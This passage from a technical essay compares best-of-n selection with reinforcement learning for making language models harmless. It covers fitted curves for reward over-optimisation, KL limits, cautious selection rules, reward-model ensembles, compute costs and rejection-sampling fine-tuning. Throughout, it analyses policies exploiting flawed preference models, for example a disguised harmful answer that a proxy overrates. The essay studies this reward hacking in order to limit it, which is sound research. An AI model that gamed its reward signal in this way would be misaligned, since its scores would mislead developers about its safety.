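The researchers instead attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra words stop helping. A harmlessness score could similarly keep rewarding apologies or warnings after they stop making an answer safer.

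### Two fitted curves and their peaks

Gao and colleagues write d for the square root of the KL divergence and fit the gain in gold score, R, with these formulas:

Best-of-n selection: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d).

Here α and β are constants for a given method and proxy, and this β is unrelated to the one that sets the KL penalty. Broadly, α describes the initial gain and β describes how strongly over-optimisation erodes it. The researchers chose the formula for best-of-n selection using results up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, then tested it up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, and it predicted the new results well. The formula for reinforcement learning can't be right for very small changes, because its slope is infinite at zero.

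The peak of each curve is where its slope is zero. For best-of-n selection the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at

d = α/(2β), with a gain of α²/(4β).

For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β ln d − β, so ln d = α/β − 1 and the peak is at

d = exp(α/β − 1), with a gain of β × exp(α/β − 1).

The table uses invented constants to show how differently the two curves can behave.

| Method | α | β | Divergence at the peak | Gain at the peak | Divergence at which the gain is gone |
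|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n selection | 1 | 0.2 | 6.25 nats | 1.25 | 25 nats |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.6 | 0.2 | 55 nats | 1.48 | 403 nats |

With these constants, best-of-n selection peaks at about 1,400 samples. Both curves are fairly flat near the top, so stopping early loses little of the gain. At half the value of d at which each method peaks, which is a quarter of the divergence at the peak, best-of-n selection already has 75% of its maximum gain and reinforcement learning has 85%. Best-of-n selection would need only about 12 samples to reach that point.

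The position of the reinforcement learning peak is very sensitive to β. If β were 0.18 instead of 0.2, the peak would move from 55 to 106 nats. A developer who estimated the constants from a few short runs could easily misjudge how long it is safe to train.

For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could use the same α for every proxy size, while β fell smoothly as the proxy grew. This agrees with the split test's finding that larger preference models are harder to exploit. They tried only two policy sizes, 1.2 and six billion parameters, and the larger policy did not exploit the proxy more. It started with better answers and gained less, but both policies peaked at almost the same divergence.

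### Equal divergence is not equal optimisation

Reinforcement learning needed much more divergence than best-of-n selection to reach the same gold score, and its score also began to fall at a much higher divergence. At 6.25 nats in the invented example, selection would be at its peak gain of 1.25, while reinforcement learning would have a similar gain of 1.04 but still be far from its peak.

In best-of-n selection, divergence from the starting model grows only with the logarithm of n. In reinforcement learning, each update builds on the last, and without a KL penalty the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Some of that divergence may be unrelated to the preference model's score. For example, a policy that switched from "cannot" to "can't" throughout its refusals would move away from the starting model without becoming safer or more dangerous.

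A developer therefore can't apply a safe divergence for one method to the other. If best-of-n selection starts to go wrong at 6 nats, a policy trained with reinforcement learning to 6 nats may still have most of its improvement to come. Applying a reinforcement learning limit of 50 nats to selection would be more dangerous in theory, but selection can't get anywhere near that divergence in practice.

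The two methods looked more alike when Gao and colleagues compared them at equal proxy scores. Early in optimisation, reinforcement learning had a lower gold score than best-of-n selection at the same proxy score, so more of its apparent gain was false, but its gold score later reached a higher peak. The proxy score is therefore a fairer basis for comparison than divergence, although it still slightly favours reinforcement learning early on.

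This may bear on the red-team test by Ganguli and colleagues, in which the largest RLHF and selection systems had equal harmlessness scores but attackers found selection harder to break. If the RLHF model was still in the early part of its curve, its score would have overstated its safety. The attackers' ratings also had problems, so this is only one possible explanation.

### The KL penalty as early stopping

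Most of the reinforcement learning runs had no KL penalty, but Gao and colleagues varied the penalty in a separate experiment. At each level of divergence, a penalty raised the policy's proxy score but not its gold score. It only made the policy settle at a smaller divergence, much as ending the run earlier would have.

In that experiment, the penalty limited how far the policy could exploit the proxy but didn't lead it to better answers. Deploying a copy saved early in training without the penalty would have worked equally well. With either method, a developer needs something other than the proxy's score to decide where to stop. The researchers warn that the result may depend heavily on their training settings, and they tested only one task.

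PPO limits each update, which also slows how quickly the policy moves away from the starting model. This limit seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit penalty did, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

### How much improvement the comparisons can support

A preference model trained on more comparisons should tolerate more optimisation. Gao and colleagues found that preference models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance, whatever their size. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons left the gold score unchanged, while training once on 8,000 improved it substantially. Above that minimum of about 2,000, more data gave higher gold scores and less over-optimisation, but they found no simple formula for the effect.

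*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* proposes one. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the limit on divergence in nats, the attainable gain grows roughly as

√( min(ln M, K) ).

In this argument, optimisation means choosing the best of many answers whose true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution. Divergence limits the gain to σ√(2K), as above. The data also limit it, because M comparisons cover at most 2M different answers and give no information about the rest. If a fraction p of the answers is relevant to a given prompt, a policy can at best pick the top one of about 2pM, for a gain of no more than σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)). The gain cannot exceed the smaller of these two limits, and the paper constructs policies that come within a constant factor of it, even when the comparisons are noisy.

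By this theory, the divergence limit should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Suppose a developer has 44,000 comparisons about harm, as Anthropic did, and 1% of the answers are relevant to each prompt. The data would then support a divergence of about 6.8 nats, which best-of-n selection reaches with about 2,400 samples. At n = 16, the number of samples limits the gain long before the data do. But the 1% is a guess, and the theory doesn't predict how fast answers deteriorate beyond the limit.

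More data would also raise the limit only slowly. If every answer were relevant, going from 30,000 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by about 10%.

To test the formula, the researchers used a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and four billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They generated 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest gold score each proxy could achieve. For the smallest proxy with noise-free labels and best-of-n selection, √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 99.0% for ln M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. With noisy labels, ln M fitted the smallest proxy slightly better than √(ln M). The evidence that returns diminish sharply is therefore much stronger than the evidence for the exact formula.

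Exponential tilting gave similar results to best-of-n selection, but the researchers trained no policy. They imitated reinforcement learning by reweighting the same 8,192 answers according to their scores. Reweighting can't produce an answer outside the sample, and the KL divergence from equal weighting can't exceed ln 8,192, or about 9 nats. Reweighting also can't carry a habit from one prompt to another. The formula therefore extends to the ideal result of reinforcement learning, but it is still unknown whether trained policies follow it.

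This study and the one by Gao and colleagues both used general prompts and gold models that score overall quality, so neither tested harmlessness specifically. Scores for dangerous requests may be far from normally distributed. Both studies also report averages, which can improve while a few answers become much more dangerous.

### Choosing more cautiously among the samples

The simplest way to limit over-optimisation in best-of-n selection is to use a smaller n. Other remedies keep n large but prevent the choice of response from depending on a single extreme score.

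Soft best-of-n selection picks one of n samples, with probability proportional to exp(score/β). As n grows, it approaches exponential tilting instead of always returning the highest-scoring answer. Aminian and colleagues prove that if scores lie between 0 and R, the method's divergence from the starting model never exceeds R/β, however many samples a developer draws. Their bounds on lost quality favour soft selection under some conditions when the preference model is inaccurate, and ordinary best-of-n selection when that model is perfect.

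They also ran a small experiment on AttaQ, a set of prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. They sampled answers from a one-billion-parameter Olmo model and used a language model to judge their true quality. With a weak preference model, ordinary selection got worse at large n, and soft selection reduced the damage. The weak model came from the Safe RLHF project. If it was that project's helpfulness model, as its name suggests, it was a poor measure of harm from the start, so the test provides little evidence about over-optimising a score meant to measure harm.

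Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, propose a more pessimistic rule. It penalises the average of new(y)/old(y), the factor by which an answer's probability has grown, instead of the average logarithm of that factor. An answer that becomes 100 times as likely contributes 100 to this average but only 4.6 to the KL divergence, so the rule strongly resists promoting very rare answers. Maximising the average score minus this penalty gives

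new(y) ∝ old(y) × max(0, score(y) − threshold),

where the size of the penalty sets the threshold. The weight grows in a straight line above the threshold instead of exponentially. On grade-school maths problems, best-of-n selection became more accurate at first and then less accurate as n grew, while the pessimistic rule did not decline.

*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (March 2026) proposes a third rule, which is to rank the samples and return a random one from a fixed top fraction. If that fraction is a tenth, no answer can become more than about ten times as likely as it was before selection, however large n is.

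The rules give these results for the disguised lock-picking instructions when n is extremely large and the scores are 0, 2 and 2.5, as before.

| Rule | Harmful answers returned |
|---|---|
| Best-of-n selection | nearly 100% |
| Soft best-of-n selection, β = 0.2 | 2.4% |
| Random choice from the top tenth | 1.0% |
| Pessimistic rule, threshold 1.5 | 0.4% |

These settings work because I chose them knowing where the mistake was, so the order of the rules means little. A setting that suits one prompt may fail on another. If only 1% of the starting model's answers were safe, a random choice from the top tenth would be harmful about 90% of the time. Choosing from a smaller fraction would raise the chance of picking a safe answer, but also the chance of picking the disguised one.

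### Whether best-of-n selection is already good enough

Huang and colleagues also ask how well any selection rule can do with an imperfect preference model. They measure the model's error, ε, as the root-mean-square difference between its score and the true reward over the starting model's answers. They then define the coverage C of a good policy as the average, over that policy's answers, of how many times more likely each is than under the starting model. In the worst case, when C is at least 16, every rule falls short of the good policy by at least

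¼ × ε × √C.

Suppose 1% of the starting model's answers are safe, and the good policy gives only those answers, in the same relative proportions. Then C = 100. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.1, the worst-case shortfall is at least 0.25. If 5% are safe, this minimum falls to 0.11. Drawing more samples can't remove the shortfall, so the developer would need a more accurate preference model or a safer starting model.

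Under this standard, best-of-n selection can't always match the pessimistic rule, even with the best choice of n. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (March 2026) disputes how much this matters. It notes that well-tuned best-of-n selection mostly beat the pessimistic rule in practice, either in quality or in the number of samples needed. It also argues that win rate is a better measure than average reward, because preference models learn from comparisons and nobody observes a true numerical reward.

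The paper measures the preference model's error as the share of random pairs it ranks wrongly. Best-of-n selection makes any answer at most n times as likely, so it can magnify these errors at most about n-fold. With a well-chosen n, the win rate of best-of-n is as close to the best possible as any rule can guarantee, apart from a logarithmic factor, but too large an n still causes over-optimisation.

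For ordinary questions this is a good defence of best-of-n selection. It is weaker for harm, because the win rate ignores severity. Instructions for picking a lock and instructions for spreading a pathogen each count as one lost comparison. The paper explains that rare answers with extreme rewards make best-of-n selection look poor by average reward but barely affect the win rate. With dangerous requests, those rare answers are often the main concern. Average reward would capture them better, but only if the reward reflected how much damage an answer could do, which pairwise comparisons don't measure.

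### Several preference models

A developer can also train several preference models and combine their scores, for example by taking the average or the lowest. If each of five models overrates a different rare answer, taking the lowest score would keep most of those answers from ranking too high, because an answer would need to do well with all five. The combined score can be used as the reward in reinforcement learning or to rank answers in best-of-n selection.

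*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* lists ensembles of preference models among the methods that can reduce over-optimisation. According to the title of a paper it cites, by Eisenstein and colleagues, ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Models that learn from the same comparisons can all make the same mistake. If crowdworkers consistently preferred a curt refusal, five preference models would probably all score it higher too, and their agreement could give developers false confidence.

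A second preference model used this way is no longer an independent check, because the policy can learn to exploit its score once that score is part of the reward. A developer who wants to keep running a split test therefore has to keep at least one preference model out of the reward.

### Fresh comparisons

The most direct way to address the problem is to collect new comparisons between answers from the optimised system, because these answers include the kinds the preference model has been overrating. If people compare the disguised lock-picking instructions with a safe answer and recognise the disguise, the next preference model can learn to score such instructions lower.

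Gao and colleagues use their reinforcement learning formula to estimate the benefit. If a developer covers the same total distance d in k equal rounds and trains a new preference model for each, the gold score increases by

βd × ln k.

At the peak of the single-round curve the gain is βd, so two rounds would increase it by 69% (ln 2). This assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. The researchers tested neither assumption, and they expect the formula to fail when rounds are very short. The formula also predicts no improvement in the part of the problem that α describes, which includes selection for random errors.

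The √(ln M) limit may not apply to fresh comparisons, because its proof assumes that developers choose the pairs without knowing anything about their rewards. Choosing pairs from the system's highest-scoring answers breaks that assumption, so well-chosen comparisons might help more than the formula implies.

The best experimental support comes from the controlled test by Bai and colleagues, in which fresher comparisons produced a better policy. But the test covered only helpfulness, and fresh comparisons were most needed for harmlessness, where the preference model had few high-scoring examples to learn from.

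## Choosing one method or combining them

A developer with a usable preference model still has to decide whether to use compute on it mainly during training or for every answer.

### What each answer costs

If generating an answer takes compute g and scoring one takes compute s, best-of-n selection takes n(g + s) per question and a trained policy takes only g. A service that answers one million questions a day using best-of-n selection with n = 16 generates and scores 16 million answers and discards 15 million of them. With a trained policy, it generates one million answers and scores none.

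If training costs T in total, it becomes the cheaper choice once the number of questions answered exceeds

V = T / ( (n − 1)g + ns ).

Both methods need human comparisons and a preference model, so the comparison can leave these out. *Llama 2* gives a rough idea of T. Meta trained each model with PPO for 200 to 400 rounds of 512 answers, and a round took about 330 seconds for the 70-billion-parameter model. Four hundred rounds would be about 205,000 answers and 37 hours. Suppose that each of these answers took 20 times as much compute as one served to a user, because the algorithm also had to score it and update the weights. Suppose also that scoring an answer takes a fifth as much compute as generating it.

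| Samples (n) | Extra cost per question, in generated answers | Questions before training is cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.8 | 1.1 million |
| 16 | 18.2 | 225,000 |
| 64 | 75.8 | 54,000 |

At one million questions a day and n = 16, the training run would save as much compute as it used in under six hours. A real project uses more compute than one run, because developers also try different settings and discard failed runs. If the whole project used 100 times as much compute, saving that amount would take about three weeks. A developer who repeated such a project every week to keep up with a new preference model would use less compute with selection, which can use the new preference model immediately.

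Selection also takes less compute if the service uses it only for questions that seem dangerous. Suppose the service receives a million questions a day. If a filter sends 2% of them to best-of-16 selection and the model answers the rest once, the service generates 1.3 million answers a day instead of 16 million. However, the filter may miss a dangerous question that looks harmless.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) points out that best-of-n selection takes more compute when answers are long. The compute also grows for models that reason at length before answering, because the service has to generate the reasoning n times too.

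### Why selected answers arrive late

Chat services usually show an answer while the model is still writing it. Best-of-n selection can't do this, because the preference model needs all n finished answers before it can pick one. Even if the service generates the answers in parallel, the user waits for the slowest one to finish and then for the scoring.

When Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers compare a selection system with an ordinary model, they held back the ordinary model's answer until both were complete, so that speed wouldn't bias the choice. The ratings therefore don't reflect the longer wait for selected answers, which users would notice.

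The delay has a safety benefit. If an answer starts well and then turns into lock-picking instructions, the preference model scores it before anyone sees it. A trained policy that streams its answer has no such check unless the developer adds a separate filter.

### How many samples a trained policy is worth

Comparing the compute used by the two methods is only fair at a value of n where best-of-n gives answers as good as the trained policy's. Two early projects suggest very different values, and both measured answer quality rather than harm.

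OpenAI's *WebGPT* compared the two methods using the same starting model and the same preference model. People preferred the best of 64 answers to the starting model's answer 68% of the time, compared with 58% for answers from the model trained with reinforcement learning.

By the Bradley-Terry formula, these rates correspond to leads of 0.75 and 0.32 points, so reinforcement learning achieved about 43% of the gain from selection. Best-of-4 selection would achieve about 44% of it if answer quality follows a normal distribution and the preference model ranks answers equally well at every n. By this rough estimate, the trained policy performed about as well as best-of-4 selection.

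The researchers suggest several reasons for the difference. The model searched the web, so 64 attempts let it visit many more sites and evaluate afterwards which had been useful. They had trained the preference model mainly on answers from the starting model and from selection, so selection may have been less able than reinforcement learning to exploit it. Reinforcement learning also needed careful tuning, as did the baseline. Adjusting the starting model's training and sampling had already closed much of the initial gap between it and the model trained with reinforcement learning.

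The advantage from searching would matter less for a request that the model should simply decline. The researchers also kept training short, stopping the largest policy after 18 rounds of PPO, at a divergence of about 12 nats. Best-of-64 selection has a divergence of only about 3.2 nats, which fits Gao and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning needs more divergence for the same gain.

Bai and colleagues got a much more favourable result for training. They first compared best-of-n selection with n = 1, 4, 16 and 64 and found that crowdworkers rated responses chosen with larger n as more helpful. They write that their final RLHF models seemed, "very roughly and heuristically", to do about as well as best-of-64 selection, or better.

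They had good reason to be cautious, because the selection systems came from an earlier stage of the project and used a preference model trained only on helpfulness, with different data and settings. The RLHF models benefited from newer comparisons, including comparisons of answers from earlier RLHF models. The result therefore supports the whole cycle of training, collecting comparisons and training again, but it can't show how many samples best-of-n selection would need to match reinforcement learning if both used the same preference model.

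In the cost example, reinforcement learning breaks even after 1.1 million questions if it is equivalent to best-of-4 selection, and after 54,000 if it is equivalent to best-of-64. A large service would reach either number quickly, but a small one might take years to reach 1.1 million.

A developer can also use the compute to run a larger model instead of drawing more samples. *WebGPT* reports that, for a fixed amount of compute per answer, a moderate amount of selection was generally best. The efficient combinations were 4 samples from a model with 760 million parameters, 16 from one with 13 billion, and 64 from one with 175 billion.

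### Fine-tuning on the selected answers

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning selects answers during training instead of when the model is used. Once the model has learned to imitate the selected answers, the procedure can be repeated with the new model.

Meta used only fine-tuning on best-of-n answers for the first four versions of its RLHF models, and then applied PPO to the fine-tuned model. *Llama 2* describes two differences between the methods. Fine-tuning samples many answers per prompt, while PPO samples one. But PPO samples from a policy that it has just updated, while fine-tuning draws a whole batch of answers before the model changes. Repeating the sampling and fine-tuning makes the second difference smaller.

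Repeating selection and training can also overcome the main limit of selection. Let F be the share of the starting model's answers that score no higher than a given answer. After best-of-n selection, this share becomes Fⁿ. If the model learned to imitate the selected answers perfectly, a second round would make it (Fⁿ)ⁿ, the same as selecting the best of n² samples from the starting model.

Suppose that only 1% of the starting model's answers to a prompt are safe and the preference model always ranks them first. One round of fine-tuning on best-of-16 answers raises the share to 15%, and a second raises it to 92%. Best-of-256 selection from the starting model reaches the same share, but it takes 256 samples for the prompt instead of 32. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) also found an advantage to repeated rounds in practice. It fine-tuned a model on 2,048 best-of-32 answers per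 round, and drawing each batch from the newest model was far more sample-efficient than drawing every batch from the starting model.

Repeated selection also compounds the preference model's mistakes. If the model overrates a disguised harmful answer, two rounds of best-of-16 selection promote that answer as strongly as one round of best-of-256, and 256 is well past the best n in the earlier example of over-optimisation.

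If every answer sampled for a prompt is harmful, so is the highest-scoring one, which the developer then trains the model to imitate. The developer can prevent this by dropping any prompt whose best answer scores too low, but the model then gets no training on the prompts where it behaves worst.

When Meta trained the third version of its model only on answers from the second, the model got worse at some things, such as writing rhyming poems. Adding the best answers from all earlier versions fixed this. Meta also drew samples only from its largest model and trained the smaller ones on them, so it didn't have to repeat the compute-heavy sampling for each model.

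Meta's preference models rated its chat model above ChatGPT on both helpfulness and safety starting with the third version, which was trained before Meta had used any PPO. Those ratings may be biased in the chat model's favour, because Meta had optimised it against the same preference models. With GPT-4 as the judge, the lead was smaller, but the latest version still won more than 60% of the time.

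For the reward in the PPO stage, Meta combined two preference models, one for safety and one for helpfulness. It used the safety score if the prompt had been marked as risky or if the safety score was below 0.15, and the helpfulness score otherwise. On Meta's safety test set, this threshold caught 55% of unsafe answers, and 89% of the answers it flagged were unsafe. Many unsafe answers could therefore still be rewarded for helpfulness on prompts not marked as risky.

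### Training a model to match the best-of-n distribution

Fine-tuning on the winners uses only one answer in n. Three methods from 2024 use the others too, by aiming directly at the distribution that selection produces. Because selection multiplies an answer's probability by about n × Fⁿ⁻¹, minimising the KL divergence from the new policy π to this distribution is the same as making

average of (n − 1) × ln F(y) − KL(π ‖ π₀)

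as high as possible, where π₀ is the starting model. This is ordinary reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, except that the reward depends on an answer's rank instead of its score. Amini, Vieira and colleagues use this objective in *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (2024).

With n = 16, an answer that beats 99% of the starting model's answers loses 0.15 points, one that beats half of them loses 10, and one that beats only 1% loses 69. The reward therefore varies little among good answers but drops sharply for the worst ones, which gives bad answers the heavier penalty that Bai and colleagues suggested. However, answers are ranked only against those of the starting model. If 99% of its answers are harmful, a harmful answer that beats 90% of the others loses only 1.6 points.

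BoNBoN, the method that Gui and colleagues propose in their paper on best-of-n selection, trains on the worst of the n answers as well as the best. It combines imitation of the best answer with a second loss, which compares how much training has changed the probability of each. Theory gives the right size for this difference. In the best-of-n distribution, the logarithm of the change should be higher for the best answer than for the worst by an average of

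(n − 1) × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1)).

For n = 8, this gap is about 18 nats. Training aims for that gap and does not reward a wider one. Gui and colleagues found that the resulting model improved substantially on the qualities people prefer, while other features of its answers changed little.

In *BOND* (2024), Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues at Google DeepMind train a policy to match the distribution of answers that best-of-n selection returns. They use two terms, which penalise the policy for writing answers that selection would rarely return and for missing answers that it would return often. To avoid drawing many samples, they train the policy towards the best of a few answers from a reference model and gradually move that reference towards the new policy. Like repeated rounds of fine-tuning, this can take the policy beyond what a single selection with small n could achieve.

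Sessa and colleagues report that their method gave better results than the other RLHF algorithms they tried. Amini and colleagues found that their trained model came closer to the performance of actual best-of-n selection than models trained with the usual reward did. These results concern reward and general preference, and none of the three papers isolates the effect on dangerous requests.

### Which combinations developers use now

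Google reported in 2025 that it used an improved version of BOND in reinforcement learning for its open model Gemma 3. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning is also still in use. Lambert treats it as a core optimisation method in the September 2026 edition of his textbook, and the open-source training library presented in *OpenRLHF* (2024) includes it alongside other methods.

The order of selection and reinforcement learning has changed, though. Meta fine-tuned on selected answers and then used PPO, while *LLM Post-Training* (2025), a survey of reasoning models, describes the reverse order. Developers first train a policy by reinforcement learning, then sample many answers from it, filter them for correctness and clarity, and mix them with other data. They use the combined set, often around 800,000 examples, for another round of supervised fine-tuning. For harmlessness, the filter would have to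 remove needless refusals as well as harmful answers, or the next model would learn to imitate them.

### Selecting from a trained policy

A developer can also train a policy with reinforcement learning and then select among its answers. This gave the best results for Sparrow, but *WebGPT* found little benefit over selection alone. The paper suggests that this may have been because both steps optimised for the same preference model, which is easy to over-optimise, and because reinforcement learning had made the policy's answers less varied, leaving fewer distinct answers to select from.

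Both problems have possible remedies. The developer can use one preference model for training and another for selection, so that an answer has to score well on both. To get more varied candidates, the developer can raise the sampling temperature, which makes improbable words more likely. For *Llama 2*'s RLHF model, the best of 10 to 100 samples scored highest at a temperature of 1.2 to 1.3. A higher score doesn't necessarily mean a safer answer, so the developer should check the setting against human labels of harm.

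### Predicting the result of selection before deployment

Selection needs no training, so a developer can estimate its behavior at many values of n from answers the starting model has already written. The simplest method is to repeatedly draw n answers, select one and judge it, but this takes a great many samples.

*WebGPT* gives a cheaper method. The developer draws one pool of N answers per question, scores them all, and considers every possible group of n from the pool. If the answers are in order from lowest to highest score, the answer in position i wins in a share

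C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n)

of the groups, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The developer then averages an independent judgement of the answers, such as a second preference model's score, using these shares as weights.

Suppose the first model ranks four answers in a pool from worst to best, and the second model scores them −1, 0.5, 2 and 1 in that order. With n = 2, their shares are 0, 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6, so the estimate is 1.25. With n = 1, the estimate is 0.63. With n = 4, selection always returns the top-ranked answer, so the estimate is 1, and two samples would be better than four.

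This method predicted people's preferences well up to n = 64. The researchers expected it to be too optimistic at much larger n, because selection would eventually favour answers that both preference models overrate. They found that the second model's score was a good guide only when they had not used reinforcement learning. A developer also can't use this method to estimate a policy's behaviour before training it, because the trained policy's answers don't exist yet.

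*Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers a harder case, where the developer can draw new samples from the model but can't see its probabilities. The developer also has a log with one answer per question and one observed result, such as a reviewer's judgement. Companies that pay to use another company's model are typically in this position.

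Their method first predicts the result for the answers that selection would return. It then corrects the prediction using the log:

estimate = predicted result of selection + w × (observed result − predicted result of the logged answer).

Selection makes the logged answer w times as likely, and the developer can estimate this weight from the answer's rank among new samples. With n = 16, an answer that beats 95% of the samples has a weight of about 7.4, and one that beats half of them has a weight of 0.0005. If a predictor gave the high-ranked answer a 90% chance of being safe and a reviewer found it harmful, the correction would be −0.9 × 7.4, or about −6.7. The developer averages these estimates over the log, so one wrong prediction has a limited effect.

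In simulations with a flawed predictor and n = 256, the uncorrected estimates were off by 0.369 on average, and their 95% confidence intervals never contained the true value. The corrected estimates were off by 0.003, and their intervals contained the true value 94% of the time. But these intervals were almost nine times as wide as at n = 8, because few logged answers rank high enough to count.

Schweisthal and colleagues also propose a cautious rule for choosing n: use selection only if even the lower end of a confidence interval shows an improvement over a single answer, and otherwise keep n = 1. They tested it on grade-school maths problems with six pairings of language model and preference model. In one pairing where a high score was a poor guide to correctness, always selecting from 256 samples often did worse than no selection. The cautious rule led to fewer harmful choices of n than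 picking the n with the highest estimate.

Nobody appears to have tried the method on harmlessness, where rare failures would make its estimates less precise. If one answer in 1,000 is dangerous, a log of 1,000 answers contains about one, and the estimate depends heavily on where that answer ranks. A developer could add extra dangerous requests to the log, but would then have to adjust for how rarely users make them.

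### Matching the method to the conditions

A busy service whose starting model rarely gives safe answers has two reasons to train with reinforcement learning. These conditions can also conflict. A busy service that wants varied answers has to decide whether the variety justifies the extra computation that best-of-n selection requires, and it could use selection only for the questions that need it. Most of the evidence concerns general quality, so a developer should repeat the comparison on dangerous requests and on harmless ones that resemble them.

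| Condition | Method to try first | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| High volume | A trained policy | Using the length of the PPO runs in *Llama 2*, a single run pays for itself after about 225,000 questions at n = 16, under the assumptions above |
| Low volume, or a preference model that changes often | Best-of-n selection | In *WebGPT*, selection needed no training and gained more than reinforcement learning |
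| Users need to see the answer as the model writes it | A trained policy | Bai and colleagues could not show selected answers until they were complete |
| No access to the weights | Best-of-n selection | Schweisthal and colleagues evaluated selection and chose n using samples alone, on maths problems |
| Safe answers are rare | Reinforcement learning or repeated rejection-sampling fine-tuning | Selection makes an answer at most n times as likely; *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* found repeated rounds more sample-efficient |
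| Varied answers matter | Best-of-n selection | Kirk and colleagues found selected summaries of different posts at least as varied as the supervised model's, and RLHF summaries less varied |
| Little trust in the preference model | Best-of-n selection with a small n, chosen using independent labels | Schweisthal and colleagues' cautious rule reduced harmful choices of n on maths problems |
| Quality matters more than cost | Selection from a trained policy, compared with selection alone | The combination worked best for Sparrow but added little in *WebGPT* |
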